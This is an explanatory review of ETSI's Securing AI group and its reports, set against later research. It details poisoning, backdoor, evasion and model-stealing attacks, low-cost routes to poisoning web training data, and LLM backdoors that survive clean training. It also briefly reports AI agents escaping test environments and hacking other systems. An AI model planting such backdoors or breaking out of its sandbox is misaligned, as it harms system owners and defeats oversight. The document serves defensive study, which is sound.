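# ETSI's Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI), 2019 to 2023, and its successor committee

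## The founding of the group in 2019 and its first problem statement

The Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) was a working group within the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It ran from October 2019 until late 2023, when a permanent ETSI committee took over its work. Its members studied attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. They published their findings mainly as reports, which describe a problem without setting requirements.

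### ETSI and its documents

ETSI is a not-for-profit membership body in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France, best known for the mobile phone standard GSM and its successors. In 2019 it had more than 850 member organisations, including companies, universities and government bodies. EU Regulation 1025/2012 designates only three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, according to ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023).

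ETSI's permanent working bodies are its technical committees, which can take on requests from the European Commission for standards that support EU law. An Industry Specification Group (ISG) has narrower powers. ETSI's Directives (2020), the rule book issued a few months after the launch, allow any four member organisations to ask the Director-General to create one. An ISG lasts at most two years unless the Director-General extends it, and it may publish only Group Reports and Group Specifications. Organisations outside ETSI can attend and contribute text for a daily fee, but they cannot vote (ETSI, *How to get involved in an ISG*). The Directives also bar an ISG from handling work that the Commission has mandated, and the current edition (ETSI, 2026) keeps that ban.

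ETSI's documents differ mainly in who approves them and what effect approval has. The definitions below come from the Directives and ETSI's public guide *Understanding standards*.

| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Report (GR) | An ISG | The same ISG | Information only; speaks for the members who took part |
| Technical Report (TR) | A technical committee | The same committee | Explanation only |
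| Technical Specification (TS) | A technical committee | The same committee | Can contain requirements, which companies may choose to follow |
| European Standard (EN) | A technical committee | National standards bodies, by vote | National bodies must adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |
| Harmonised standard | A technical committee, at the Commission's request | National standards bodies, by vote | Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, following it gives a presumption of conformity with a law |

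Companies are not obliged to follow even a European Standard. National standards bodies must adopt it, and by default they have three months to announce it and six more to publish it as a national standard. A harmonised standard, which an ISG could not write, gives manufacturers more reason to follow it because they can cite it as evidence that a product meets the law.

### The launch

ETSI (2019) announced the new group on 1 October 2019. The founding members it named were the British telecoms company BT, the consultancy Cadzow Communications, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, the Spanish operator Telefónica, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security. All five came from telecoms or security, and none had AI as its main business. The group first met on 23 October in Sophia Antipolis. At its second meeting, in January 2020, it appointed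 Alex Leadbeater of BT as chair, with Kate Reed of the NCSC and Tieyan Li of Huawei as first and second vice chairs (ETSI, 2020).

In its announcement, ETSI justified the group by warning that autonomous machines might make decisions that "act against the relying parties", meaning the people and organisations who depend on them, either by design or through someone's malicious intent. Security teams normally work in a cycle of identifying risks, protecting against them, detecting attacks and responding. ETSI thought this cycle needed a fresh look once one of the machines involved makes its own decisions. Read literally, ETSI's warning is about AI that turns on its users, but the group's first report contains very little about this and mostly concerns outsiders who tamper with machine-learning systems.

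The remit itself was broader, and had three parts:

- securing AI from attack, where AI is a component that needs defending;
- mitigating against AI, where AI is itself the problem or makes a conventional attack stronger;
- using AI to improve conventional security measures.

ETSI initially proposed three pieces of work. The first was a threat ontology, a formal description of the field's concepts and how they relate, because people in different industries did not agree on what counts as an attack on AI. The second was a problem statement to guide the rest of the work. ETSI modelled the plan for it on an earlier document about network functions virtualisation, the practice of running telecoms equipment as software on ordinary servers, and credited that document with shaping the whole virtualisation programme. The third was a report on the data supply chain, which covers where training data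 come from and the steps they pass through. By January 2020 the group had added a report on mitigations and work on security testing.

### The claim to be first

Electronic Specifier's *Report paves the way for first world standards in securing AI*, a trade-press article on the group's first report, described the group as "the first standardisation initiative dedicated to securing AI". It quoted Leadbeater as saying there was plenty of discussion of AI ethics but "none on standards around securing AI".

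Two other standards efforts were already under way. In October 2019, the month ETSI launched its group, the US standards agency NIST published a draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning and defences against them. NIST was still reviewing comments in December 2020 and never finished that version. It replaced the draft with a new one, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). The international bodies ISO and IEC published their *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* in May 2020, seven months before ETSI's report. It has a chapter on security threats specific to AI, with headings that include data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model stealing. These correspond to three of the four attack types that ETSI later defined.

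Leadbeater's "none" was therefore an overstatement, but the claim about the group is more defensible if read narrowly. ISO and IEC treated security as one part of a survey of trustworthiness, and NIST's draft was a single paper on terminology, whereas ETSI had set up a group with a programme of work devoted solely to security. It was probably the first standards organisation to do so. The group knew of the NIST draft, since it listed it in the bibliography of its first report.

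### The Problem Statement

ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* as GR SAI 004 in December 2020. In its 2019 announcement, ETSI had promised a specification that would rank threats by priority and recommend actions. The published version is a 24-page survey, issued as a Group Report, with no ranking of threats and no chapter of recommendations.

The group began by defining artificial intelligence as a system's ability to handle representations, explicit or implicit, and procedures to perform "tasks that would be considered intelligent if performed by ...". The definition is very broad, as the group conceded, and relies on an everyday notion of intelligence that it does not explain. This makes little practical difference, because the group then limited itself to machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data.

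The problem statement divided the life of a machine-learning system into eight stages and showed in a table which of the three classic properties of information security were at risk in each. Confidentiality means only authorised people have access to information. Integrity means information and the methods of processing it are accurate and complete. Availability means authorised users can access the system when they need it. The group included only risks specific to machine learning and left out those that any software has.

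| Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | – | Poisoned or carelessly collected data | – |
| Data curation | – | False labels; damage done while repairing or converting data | – |
| Model design | – | – | – |
| Software build | – | – | – |
| Training | Leaks of training data | Backdoors; tampering with the learning algorithm | Poisoning that spoils the model's results |
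| Testing | – | – | Inputs on which the model fails its specification |
| Deployment | Exposure of the training data or the model | Evasion; backdoors that a trigger sets off | Inputs that make the system fail or malfunction |
| Upgrades | – | Backdoors that an update sets off | Poisoned parameters |

The group regarded training as the most critical stage, because it sets the system's baseline behaviour. One attack it described at this stage, from a 2017 paper by Congzheng Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Vitaly Shmatikov, makes a model leak its own training data. Malicious training code adds made-up examples to the data set, with labels that encode facts about the real data. The model learns these examples along with the real ones. The attacker then feeds the made-up inputs to the trained model and decodes the facts from its answers, without seeing its parameters.

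More information can leak once a model is deployed. In membership inference, someone with access to a model works out whether a particular record was in its training set, which matters if the set is, for example, a list of patients. In model inversion, the attacker works backwards from a model's output to the input that produced it.

The columns of the table are not sharply distinct. The group counted wrong answers as a loss of availability if poisoned training data caused them, and as a loss of integrity if an attacker forced them out of a model already in use. A user would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

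### Four attacks and three attackers

In a poisoning attack, someone interferes with a model, normally during training, so that it fails or behaves as the attacker wants. The most direct way is to add false or wrongly labelled data to the training set. For instance, spam messages labelled "legitimate" would teach a mail filter to let spam through. Such data can be very hard to notice because training sets are so large and come from so many places. The group also counted interference with the learning algorithm as poisoning. Its example was federated learning, where many parties each train a model on their own data and then combine the results, so one dishonest party can skew the combined model. The group also included replacing a deployed model's files, which it compared to a traditional cyber-attack. Including this is hard to reconcile with its own statement that poisoning takes place only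 in training.

An evasion attack, or input attack, changes the model's input and leaves the model itself unaltered. Changing a few pixels can be enough to make an image classifier name the wrong object. The group cited 2018 work by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, in which a small alteration to a traffic sign completely changed how a vision system interpreted it. In such a case, nobody has broken into the system, and it is working as its makers built it.

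In a backdoor attack, the attacker embeds a special pattern in the model during training. Once the model is in use, an input that contains this pattern triggers the hidden behaviour. For example, a face-recognition lock could work normally for months but open for anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Developers also often build new models on top of existing ones, and a new model can inherit a backdoor from the old one.

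A reverse engineering attack tries to uncover secret information about how a model works or what data went into it. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that an outsider can query an online prediction service and use the answers to build a model that does much the same job. The group largely left defences against all four attacks to its later report on mitigations.

It also sorted attackers by how much they know. All of them know the system's inputs and outputs. A full knowledge attacker also knows its internal design and operation, a partial knowledge attacker knows these to a limited extent, and a zero knowledge attacker knows neither. Researchers more often speak of white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks. The term "zero knowledge" can confuse readers of a security document, because cryptographers use it for a way of proving a statement without revealing anything else.

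### How real the attacks were

The group wrote that theoretical attacks on AI had become plentiful, but that practical ones "with sufficient motivation and impact are less common". It attributed this to attackers' lack of motive or reward.

Its chapter of real-world cases supports this, perhaps more than the group intended. Of the six cases, the one on ad-blockers draws on a 2019 research paper that identified nine classes of attack on software that recognises advertisements by their appearance. The one on disguised malware describes a defence, a new detector that its designers tested on almost 70,000 samples. The cases on handwriting, synthetic speech and chatbots cover what such systems can do and how a criminal might misuse them. The case on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of a person, is the only one that describes harm already done, including hoaxes and financial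 fraud, and the targets there are people rather than AI systems.

A better example of an attack on an AI system appears in a different chapter. In 2016 internet trolls manipulated a Microsoft chatbot into posting highly offensive messages within hours of its launch. The group classed this as bias, and added that bias "does not necessarily represent a security issue". It took a similar view of explainability, which it thought had more to do with trust than security.

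In January 2025 the group's successor committee reissued the report as TR 104 221 and rewrote the remark about practical attacks. The new edition (ETSI, 2025) reports that serious attacks are increasingly common, particularly those that use generative AI or impersonate someone, and cites a forecast that they will grow. It keeps the same four attack types and has no separate entry for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. It also keeps the same six cases and the sentence before them, which describes many adversarial attacks as "of academic interest only".

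## The 2021 reports on mitigations and the data supply chain

The group turned from attacks to defences in March 2021 with GR SAI 005, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report*. The report surveys defences for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In August 2021 the group published GR SAI 002, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security*, on protecting training data.

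### The grid of defences

ETSI sorted defences by the attack they address and by whether they change the model. "Model enhancement" measures alter the model itself, for example its parameters or the way it learns. "Model-agnostic" measures leave the model as it is and add something around it, such as a filter on its inputs. The difference matters to a company that has bought a model and cannot retrain it, because only model-agnostic measures are open to it. (The group wrote the reverse at this point, evidently by a slip.)

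Poisoning, backdoors and evasion mean much the same here as in the problem statement, but the group split reverse engineering into model stealing and data extraction. In model stealing, an attacker copies a model's abilities, either by reading its parameters from the device that runs it or by querying it and training a substitute on the answers. In data extraction, an attacker queries a model to learn about its training data, using membership inference or model inversion.

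| Attack | Target | Model enhancement | Model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Better data; removing harmful examples; blocking poison during training | Combining several models' outputs |
| Backdoor | Training | Better data; removing harmful examples; finding triggers in the data; repairing the model | Detecting or disabling triggers in inputs; testing the model for backdoors |
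| Evasion | Deployed model | Preprocessing data; hardening the model; measuring its robustness | Detecting or cleaning altered inputs; combining several models' outputs |
| Model stealing | Deployed model | Watermarks that prove ownership | Query limits; spotting suspicious queries; less precise outputs; fingerprints that identify copies |
| Data extraction | Deployed model | Removing private details from data; training methods that protect privacy | Query limits; less precise confidence scores |

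The two columns are not strict categories. Measuring robustness appears under model enhancement, although the group conceded that it does not modify the model.

Watermarking adapts the backdoor attack into a harmless way to identify stolen models. The owner trains a model to give set answers to a few secret inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. Watermarking does not prevent theft, and it fails if the thief keeps the copy private.

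### Three defences, step by step

**Activation clustering** looks for backdoors in training data. Suppose an attacker puts a small sticker on some photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The method, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed, works as follows:

1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data.
2. The defender runs each training image through the network and records the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes just before it chooses a label.
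3. For each label, a clustering algorithm splits the images into groups with similar activations.
4. The defender looks for a label whose images fall into two distinct groups. Real speed limit signs and stickered stop signs have the same label here, but the network recognises them by different features.
5. The defender removes the suspicious group and retrains the network.

ETSI warned that statistical differences of this kind may be peculiar to particular data sets.

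**Adversarial training** prepares a model for evasion by including attacks in its training. The developer alters training examples so that they fool the model, keeps the correct labels, and trains on the result. Researchers usually write this as a min-max problem, a formula that the group left out:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, δ is the attacker's change to the input, and ε is the largest change allowed. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part finds the allowed change that gives the current model the highest loss, and the outer part finds the parameters that make the average of these losses lowest.

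Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm calculates which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest and makes that change. If the total change exceeds ε, the algorithm reduces it to that limit. After several rounds, the developer updates the model on the altered image and moves on to the next image.

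ETSI rated PGD training as comparatively effective, even against attackers who know about it, but warned that the protection is too weak for some applications and that training takes longer. The formula also limits training to changes no larger than ε.

**Randomised smoothing** offers a guarantee. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, the developer trains a classifier on images with random Gaussian noise added. To classify a new image, the system makes many noisy copies, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the noisy copies look much as they did before, so the vote can shift only a little. The result cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than the certified radius R:

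R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The strength of the noise is σ, its standard deviation. The winning class gets a share pA of the votes and the runner-up a share pB. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives about 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

This radius is a straight-line distance across all the pixel values together. If the values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who alters a single value can move it by nearly 0.64 without changing the result. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and an attacker who alters all of them equally can move each by only 0.0017, less than half a brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. Stronger noise would widen the radius if the votes stayed the same, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers pA.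 Because the system estimates the vote shares from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

ETSI's report describes smoothing without a formula. It describes the last step as training a final model on the noisy data, which leaves out the vote that the guarantee depends on.

### How long the defences last

ETSI wrote that researchers were proposing and breaking defences against evasion "at high speed", and that most of these defences address one kind of attack and fail once the attacker adapts. Attackers could already get around gradient masking, which hides the information they use to work out harmful changes to inputs. The group still saw some value in a breakable defence, because the attacker has to work to get around it.

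Defences with a mathematical proof last longer, but only if the real attack fits the assumptions of the proof. Smoothing protects against changes that are small in total pixel distance, a measure that matches human perception poorly. A sticker on a road sign is a large change by this measure, although a driver would ignore it. Methods that exhaustively verify a network's robustness worked only on small networks. Researchers were still studying how defences against different attacks interfere with each other.

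The group concluded that particular defences may lose their effect while the reasoning behind them stays useful. Later evidence supports at least the first part of this conclusion. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that one poisoning attack on language models survived all eleven data-level defences they tried, including a form of activation clustering.

### Tampering with the data supply chain

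A developer who cannot reliably find poison in a data set has more reason to control how the data got there. ETSI described four ways to tamper with training data:

- Label modification changes the labels on examples, so that the model learns wrong answers.
- Data injection adds malicious examples, or noise that dilutes the useful ones.
- Data modification alters existing examples, which requires full access to the training set.
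- Data reordering changes only the order in which the model sees the examples. The group took this from a paper that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had published a few months earlier.

An attacker can most easily inject data while a developer is acquiring it from websites, sensors or outside suppliers. Modifying data is easiest during curation, because the people who clean, convert and label it need permission to change it. False labels can also enter at this stage, and some companies give the labelling to contractors. Reordering happens during training. Developers often retrain a deployed model on new data from its use, which gives an attacker another chance to inject examples.

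The group gave four cases of what poisoned data can do, two of them from research. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed that poisoned training data could make a spam filter unusable. Other researchers added malicious records to a medical data set used to determine doses of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. A fairly small number of these records greatly changed the dose for more than half of the patients.

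The other two cases happened outside the laboratory. One was the chatbot that learned offensive language from its users. The group had classed this as bias in its problem statement, but now called it "a coordinated campaign of data poisoning". In the other, someone submitted many near-identical files, most of which could not run, to a website that scans for malware, apparently so that it would class them as a known family of ransomware. Both attacks used a channel that was open to the public and did not require breaking into a supplier.

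### Ways to protect the data

ETSI reviewed six kinds of protection, starting with standard cybersecurity practice. This includes software updates, strong passwords, access limited to those who need it, and security terms in suppliers' contracts. These measures work against many threats to data because attackers often get in by ordinary means such as phishing. Engineers had done less to adapt these measures to AI.

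Law offered less because most of the laws the group examined, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protect personal privacy and barely address whether data are fit for training. The group even thought the right to have one's data erased could be a weakness, since many people using it together could undermine a model trained on their data. General security standards gave companies useful checklists, but none dealt with AI data supply chains.

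Federated learning makes poisoning less effective in some cases, because each party controls only part of the data and an attacker has less influence over the whole. But there are also more parties to check for dishonesty, and the updates they send can reveal something about the private data behind them.

Cryptography can show whether anyone has changed the data. The owner computes a hash, a short code that changes if the data change, and signs it digitally. Anyone who receives the data can check the signature, recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one. For large data sets, a hash tree combines many hashes into one, so the owner needs to sign only that one.

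To protect the whole chain, a developer would also have to sign records of the preprocessing, training settings, random seeds and test results. Checking all of these essentially means training the model again. Checking only some steps takes less work, but the group warned that a strong attacker would probably get past such a check. A hash also cannot show that the data were sound to begin with. If someone poisons a data set before its owner signs it, it will still pass every later check.

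The last kind of protection is to analyse the data or the model for signs of poison. One method, reject on negative impact, drops examples that make the model noticeably less accurate. Another groups data by source and discards sources that look abnormal. A third removes outliers, but an attacker can defeat it by slowly shifting what counts as normal. ISG SAI justified searching for unusual examples by arguing that poison has to lie outside the normal range of inputs to have much effect. The experiments of 2026 have since undermined that argument.

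Because techniques change so quickly, the group thought that future standards might have to leave them out. It suggested five general principles instead:

- Use hash checks, and make them as thorough as the risk requires.
- Where possible, fine-tune or regularly retrain models on data from a trusted source.
- Follow standard cybersecurity practice, including giving people only the access they need.
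- Keep logs at every stage of processing and deployment.
- Follow standard supply chain guidance, and assess data and models like any other component.

### The 2021 findings against later evidence

In 2021 ETSI found no legal, policy or standards framework specifically for data supply chains. It also knew of no published case in which tampering with such a supply chain had caused substantial real-world harm, but noted that these attacks are hard to detect, so the lack of reports did not prove that none had occurred.

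The first finding is out of date with respect to guidance. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued *AI Data Security*, which has a chapter on the data supply chain. Britain's NCSC, a founding member of the ETSI group, co-wrote it. The guidance is not legally binding. The European Standard of December 2025 also has provisions on data.

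Much of the agencies' advice resembles the group's, including the use of hashes, signatures and records of where data came from, but it is more specific about data from the web. Some large data sets are lists of links to images on other people's websites. If a website's owner lets the domain lapse, an attacker can buy it and replace the images. The agencies estimated that buying enough domains to poison a data set effectively would cost about $1,000 for many data sets and as little as $60 for some. Hashes of the original images, stored with the list, would expose the change.

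Wikipedia is vulnerable for a different reason, because it publishes copies of its content at known times. An attacker can edit it just before a copy is made and have the edits included before anyone corrects them. The agencies cited an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. Data crawled from the open web are even harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies advised organisations not to use such data if they cannot check them.

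When discussing real-world harm, the agencies relied on research into what attackers could do and named no case of actual damage. The lack of named cases only weakly supports the group's second finding, because the agencies were not compiling a record of incidents.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers had long measured poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. At that share, poisoning a large model would mean planting an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models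 to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

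Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more harmful behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that operate a computer. The 4-billion-parameter agent carried out the attacker's chosen action in at least one of 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger, and on 10.5% with another. The smallest model's figures were 13.1% and 2.1%. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

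These models were trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000. The two results therefore do not show that 250 documents can reliably plant a lasting backdoor of this kind. But Hu and colleagues still had some success with the 4-billion-parameter model when poison made up 0.0005% of its training data, or about 500,000 tokens. Their more effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, which is hard to reconcile with ISG SAI's view that poison has to stand out.

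Some attacks depend on the share of training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that poison lowers a model's general quality more as the poisoned share grows. The success of the attack that Draganov and colleagues studied also depended on the share. Developers can therefore dilute some kinds of poison with clean data, but this did not work against the gibberish backdoor.

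An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment planted on a web page would end up there. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. In simulations, 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of those pages to plain text, and 5.5% of these passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply success on about 0.13% of all pages, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The team planted nothing on live websites and used the filters of only one open data set.

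They also trained models on text that favoured one brand over another. Further training on clean data weakened this bias, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained at 709 million and above. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The results may differ because a general preference shows up in ordinary use, while a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

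These results weaken the case for retraining on trusted data, one of the group's five principles. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. But the backdoor in the agents that Hu and colleagues built remained after three stages of clean training.

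## The threat ontology of 2022 and the group's last reports

The threat ontology that the group had planned since its launch came out in January 2022 as GR SAI 001, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022). The successor committee published a revision in March 2025 as TS 104 050, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025). The two editions share most of their text.

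According to *ETSI GR SAI 001 V 1.1.1*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the ontology was meant to give different industries a shared account of what an attack on AI is and how such attacks arise and spread. The group needed a shared account too, since it had changed its own label for the Microsoft chatbot episode.

### From a taxonomy to an ontology

ETSI already had a taxonomy of threats in an older specification on risk analysis (TS 102 165-1). It divides threats into interception, manipulation, denial of service and repudiation (denying that one did something). Manipulation includes forgery, and data poisoning also belongs there, as a form of information corruption.

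The only relation in such a tree is "is a", and ETSI pointed out that this leaves out attacks with several steps. An attacker may have to intercept data to pose as an authorised user, and pose as that user to corrupt the data. The tree can include each of these acts but cannot show that one makes the next possible. It also cannot represent one-sided relations such as trust, where a pupil should trust a teacher but the teacher need not trust the pupil.

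An ontology adds other relations and gives each one a name. A common way to write them, in a web standard called the Resource Description Framework, is as triples of subject, predicate and object. ETSI's basic example is "threat agent – enacts – threat", where the threat agent is whoever or whatever carries out the attack. Both editions define their main terms through relations of this kind:

- A **threat** is the potential cause of an incident that may harm a system or organisation. It consists of an asset, a threat agent, and an adverse action by that agent on that asset.
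- A **vulnerability** is a weakness that one or more threats can exploit.

Under these definitions, a model that misreads altered images has a weakness, but that weakness is a vulnerability only if an attacker can get altered images to the model.

As an example, suppose a company hires a contractor to label photographs of road signs, and the contractor deliberately labels some stop signs as speed limit signs. Written as triples, the case looks like this:

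| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | is a | threat agent |
| Road-sign data set | is a | asset |
| False labelling | is a | information corruption |
| Contractor | enacts | false labelling |
| False labelling | modifies | road-sign data set |
| Road-sign data set | has weakness | unchecked labels |
| False labelling | exploits | unchecked labels |
| Sign classifier | learns from | road-sign data set |
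| False labelling | may lead to | car missing a stop sign |
| Second labeller | protects | road-sign data set |

A taxonomy could record only the "is a" rows. The other rows let a program trace consequences from the contractor, through the false labels and the data set, to the sign classifier, which the contractor never touched. If another product is trained on the same data, adding one triple includes it in the analysis.

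ETSI left most of this work to its readers. Neither edition has a full list of relations, and "learns from" in the example is not an ETSI term. Two companies could therefore describe the same attack with different predicates, and their software would not match the two descriptions. In 2022 the group "strongly recommended" rewriting ETSI's existing lists of threats and countermeasures as an ontology, but did not rewrite them itself. The 2025 edition drops the recommendation, and the rewritten lists are still missing.

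Both editions also illustrate an ontology with a formula:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + µ

In the formula, Y is the domain to explain, each X is a concept, each β is the strength of that concept's relation to the domain, and µ covers unknown concepts. This loses what makes an ontology useful, because each relation gets a number instead of a name, so the formula cannot distinguish "protects" from "modifies". It also links concepts only to the domain as a whole, not to each other.

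### Do, learn and reveal

The most usable part of the document classifies attacks on AI by what the attacker wants the model to do wrong. This classification is the same in both editions.

- **Do:** the attacker controls the input but not the model, and crafts an input that produces a wrong output. This is evasion. For example, a malware author alters a program until a security product that uses machine learning classes it as harmless.
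- **Learn:** the attacker controls the training data or the model, and poisons it. The aim may be to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor.
- **Reveal:** the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data, in order to steal the model, expose private data or prepare another attack.

The problem statement's four attack types fit into these three groups, with poisoning and backdoors both under "learn". Real attacks can involve more than one group. For example, an attacker might copy a model, use the copy to find inputs that fool it, and then use those inputs on the original. A backdoor also involves two groups, because planting it falls under "learn" and triggering it falls under "do".

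ETSI added the aim of "reputational compromise", in which an attacker tries to destroy people's trust in an AI system. This aim has little to do with any particular output. For instance, an attacker might flood a security analyst with false alarms until the analyst ignores the tool. Attackers also benefit when people trust a system too much. An AI virus scanner may recognise only the malware families in its training data, and users who do not know this will rely on it to catch new ones.

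### AI as attacker, target and defender

The group's terms of reference covered AI as something to protect, as a threat and as a defence, and the ontology includes all three. AI that needs protection is an asset of the system, as are its training data. AI used to attack is a threat agent, and AI used to defend is a countermeasure, such as a program that watches a network for unusual behaviour. One system can have two of these roles. For example, a virus scanner protects a computer but is also a target for malware authors, who try to fool it.

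The editions differ in how they model the attacker. In 2022 the group called an AI threat agent an "instance" of a threat agent, meaning a single member of a class. ETSI (2025) calls it a "specialisation", meaning a narrower class that inherits the properties of the wider one and can add its own. The change is an improvement, because AI attackers are a kind of attacker, not one individual. The new class adds the abilities to observe, react and learn. An AI attacker can see which attempts fail and change its approach, and an AI defence can do the same. ETSI noted that intelligence does not help the attacker if there is only one way to carry out an attack and the defender can block it.

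A case from June 2026 closely fits this description. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes an attacker who built a laboratory for malware that could escape detection. Several AI agents looked for new techniques in security research, tested malicious code against different security products and reported the results.

### Does AI change only the likelihood of an attack?

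ETSI calculates risk by multiplying the impact of an attack by its likelihood, a method set out in the 2022 edition. Impact ranges from 1, for minor damage, to 3, for damage that threatens the business. Likelihood is a weighted sum of five factors: knowledge of the system, time, expertise, opportunity and equipment.

Both editions claim that AI mostly makes attacks more likely and that "the impact of an attack is immutable irrespective of the mode of attack". One of their examples is a fraud in which fraudsters used software to imitate a voice and persuaded an employee of an energy company to transfer $240,000. A talented human mimic could have caused the same loss, but this kind of fraud becomes more likely once anyone can buy the software.

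Evidence from 2026 supports the claim about likelihood. In February, according to GAO, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, getting into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. In ETSI's terms, AI had lowered the expertise the attack required. But the devices had weak passwords and no second login step, so ordinary precautions would probably have stopped much of it. GAO based its account on industry reporting.

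The claim about impact is weaker. GAO concluded that AI magnifies both the "reach and impact" of traditional attacks, though its two cases mainly show greater reach. Whether this contradicts ETSI depends on whose losses count. A stolen password does about the same damage to its owner whether a person or a program uses it, but a campaign against a thousand companies at once affects an insurer or a government much more than an attack on one of them.

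ETSI's position is hard to maintain even for a single victim. In both editions, ETSI accepts that AI may make it much harder to respond to attacks in time, and an intruder who stays longer can usually do more damage. GAO also found that AI makes attacks more precise, which could help an attacker find a victim's most valuable data.

Only the 2022 edition argues for the claim that AI should have no effect on impact; the 2025 edition repeats the claim without the argument. In 2022 the group reasoned that if a system serves the same purpose with or without AI, its failure does the same harm. This reasoning covers AI inside the system under attack but does not apply to an attacker who uses AI. The group also conceded that adding AI usually changes what a system is for, and therefore the impact of a failure.

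ETSI made a related claim that holds up better. It said that an attacker's use of AI adds little to the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can get in, unless the target is itself an AI component. GAO's warning that generative AI can expand the attack surface does not contradict this, because GAO was writing about the tools that defenders install.

### Agents without an attacker

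OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report of December 2026. The classes in ETSI's ontology can describe such an event, and the 2022 edition lists "AI acting in lieu of a (human) threat agent" as one of the roles of AI. But the ontology doesn't explain why it would happen. Both editions assume that an attacker wants something, such as information or disruption, and uses AI for speed and scale. An agent may instead break into a system while pursuing a task, without anyone having wanted the break-in.

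NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) accounts for these cases by separating cyberattacks on AI systems from harms that come from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A company whose risk assessment considers only who would want to attack it, and how able they are, will miss the chance that its own agent causes the incident.

### General intelligence and the scope of the ontology

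Both editions cover only "weak AI", which they describe as software for specific, pre-defined reasoning tasks, on the grounds that anything more is "likely to be decades away at least". The passage conflates general intelligence with "independent sentience". ETSI's 2025 edition defines general intelligence as the ability to apply intelligence to any intellectual task at a human level. Narrow intelligence applies to only one context, such as driving or speech recognition.

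Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will match people across most intellectual work range from a few years to several decades. ETSI could still be right, but "at least" is much too confident. More importantly, many current systems fit neither definition. GAO describes agents that can carry out several stages of a cyberattack with little human input. These agents may be worse than people at many tasks, but they are not confined to one context or to pre-defined steps. Limiting the ontology to narrow AI therefore left out systems that already existed when the 2025 edition appeared.

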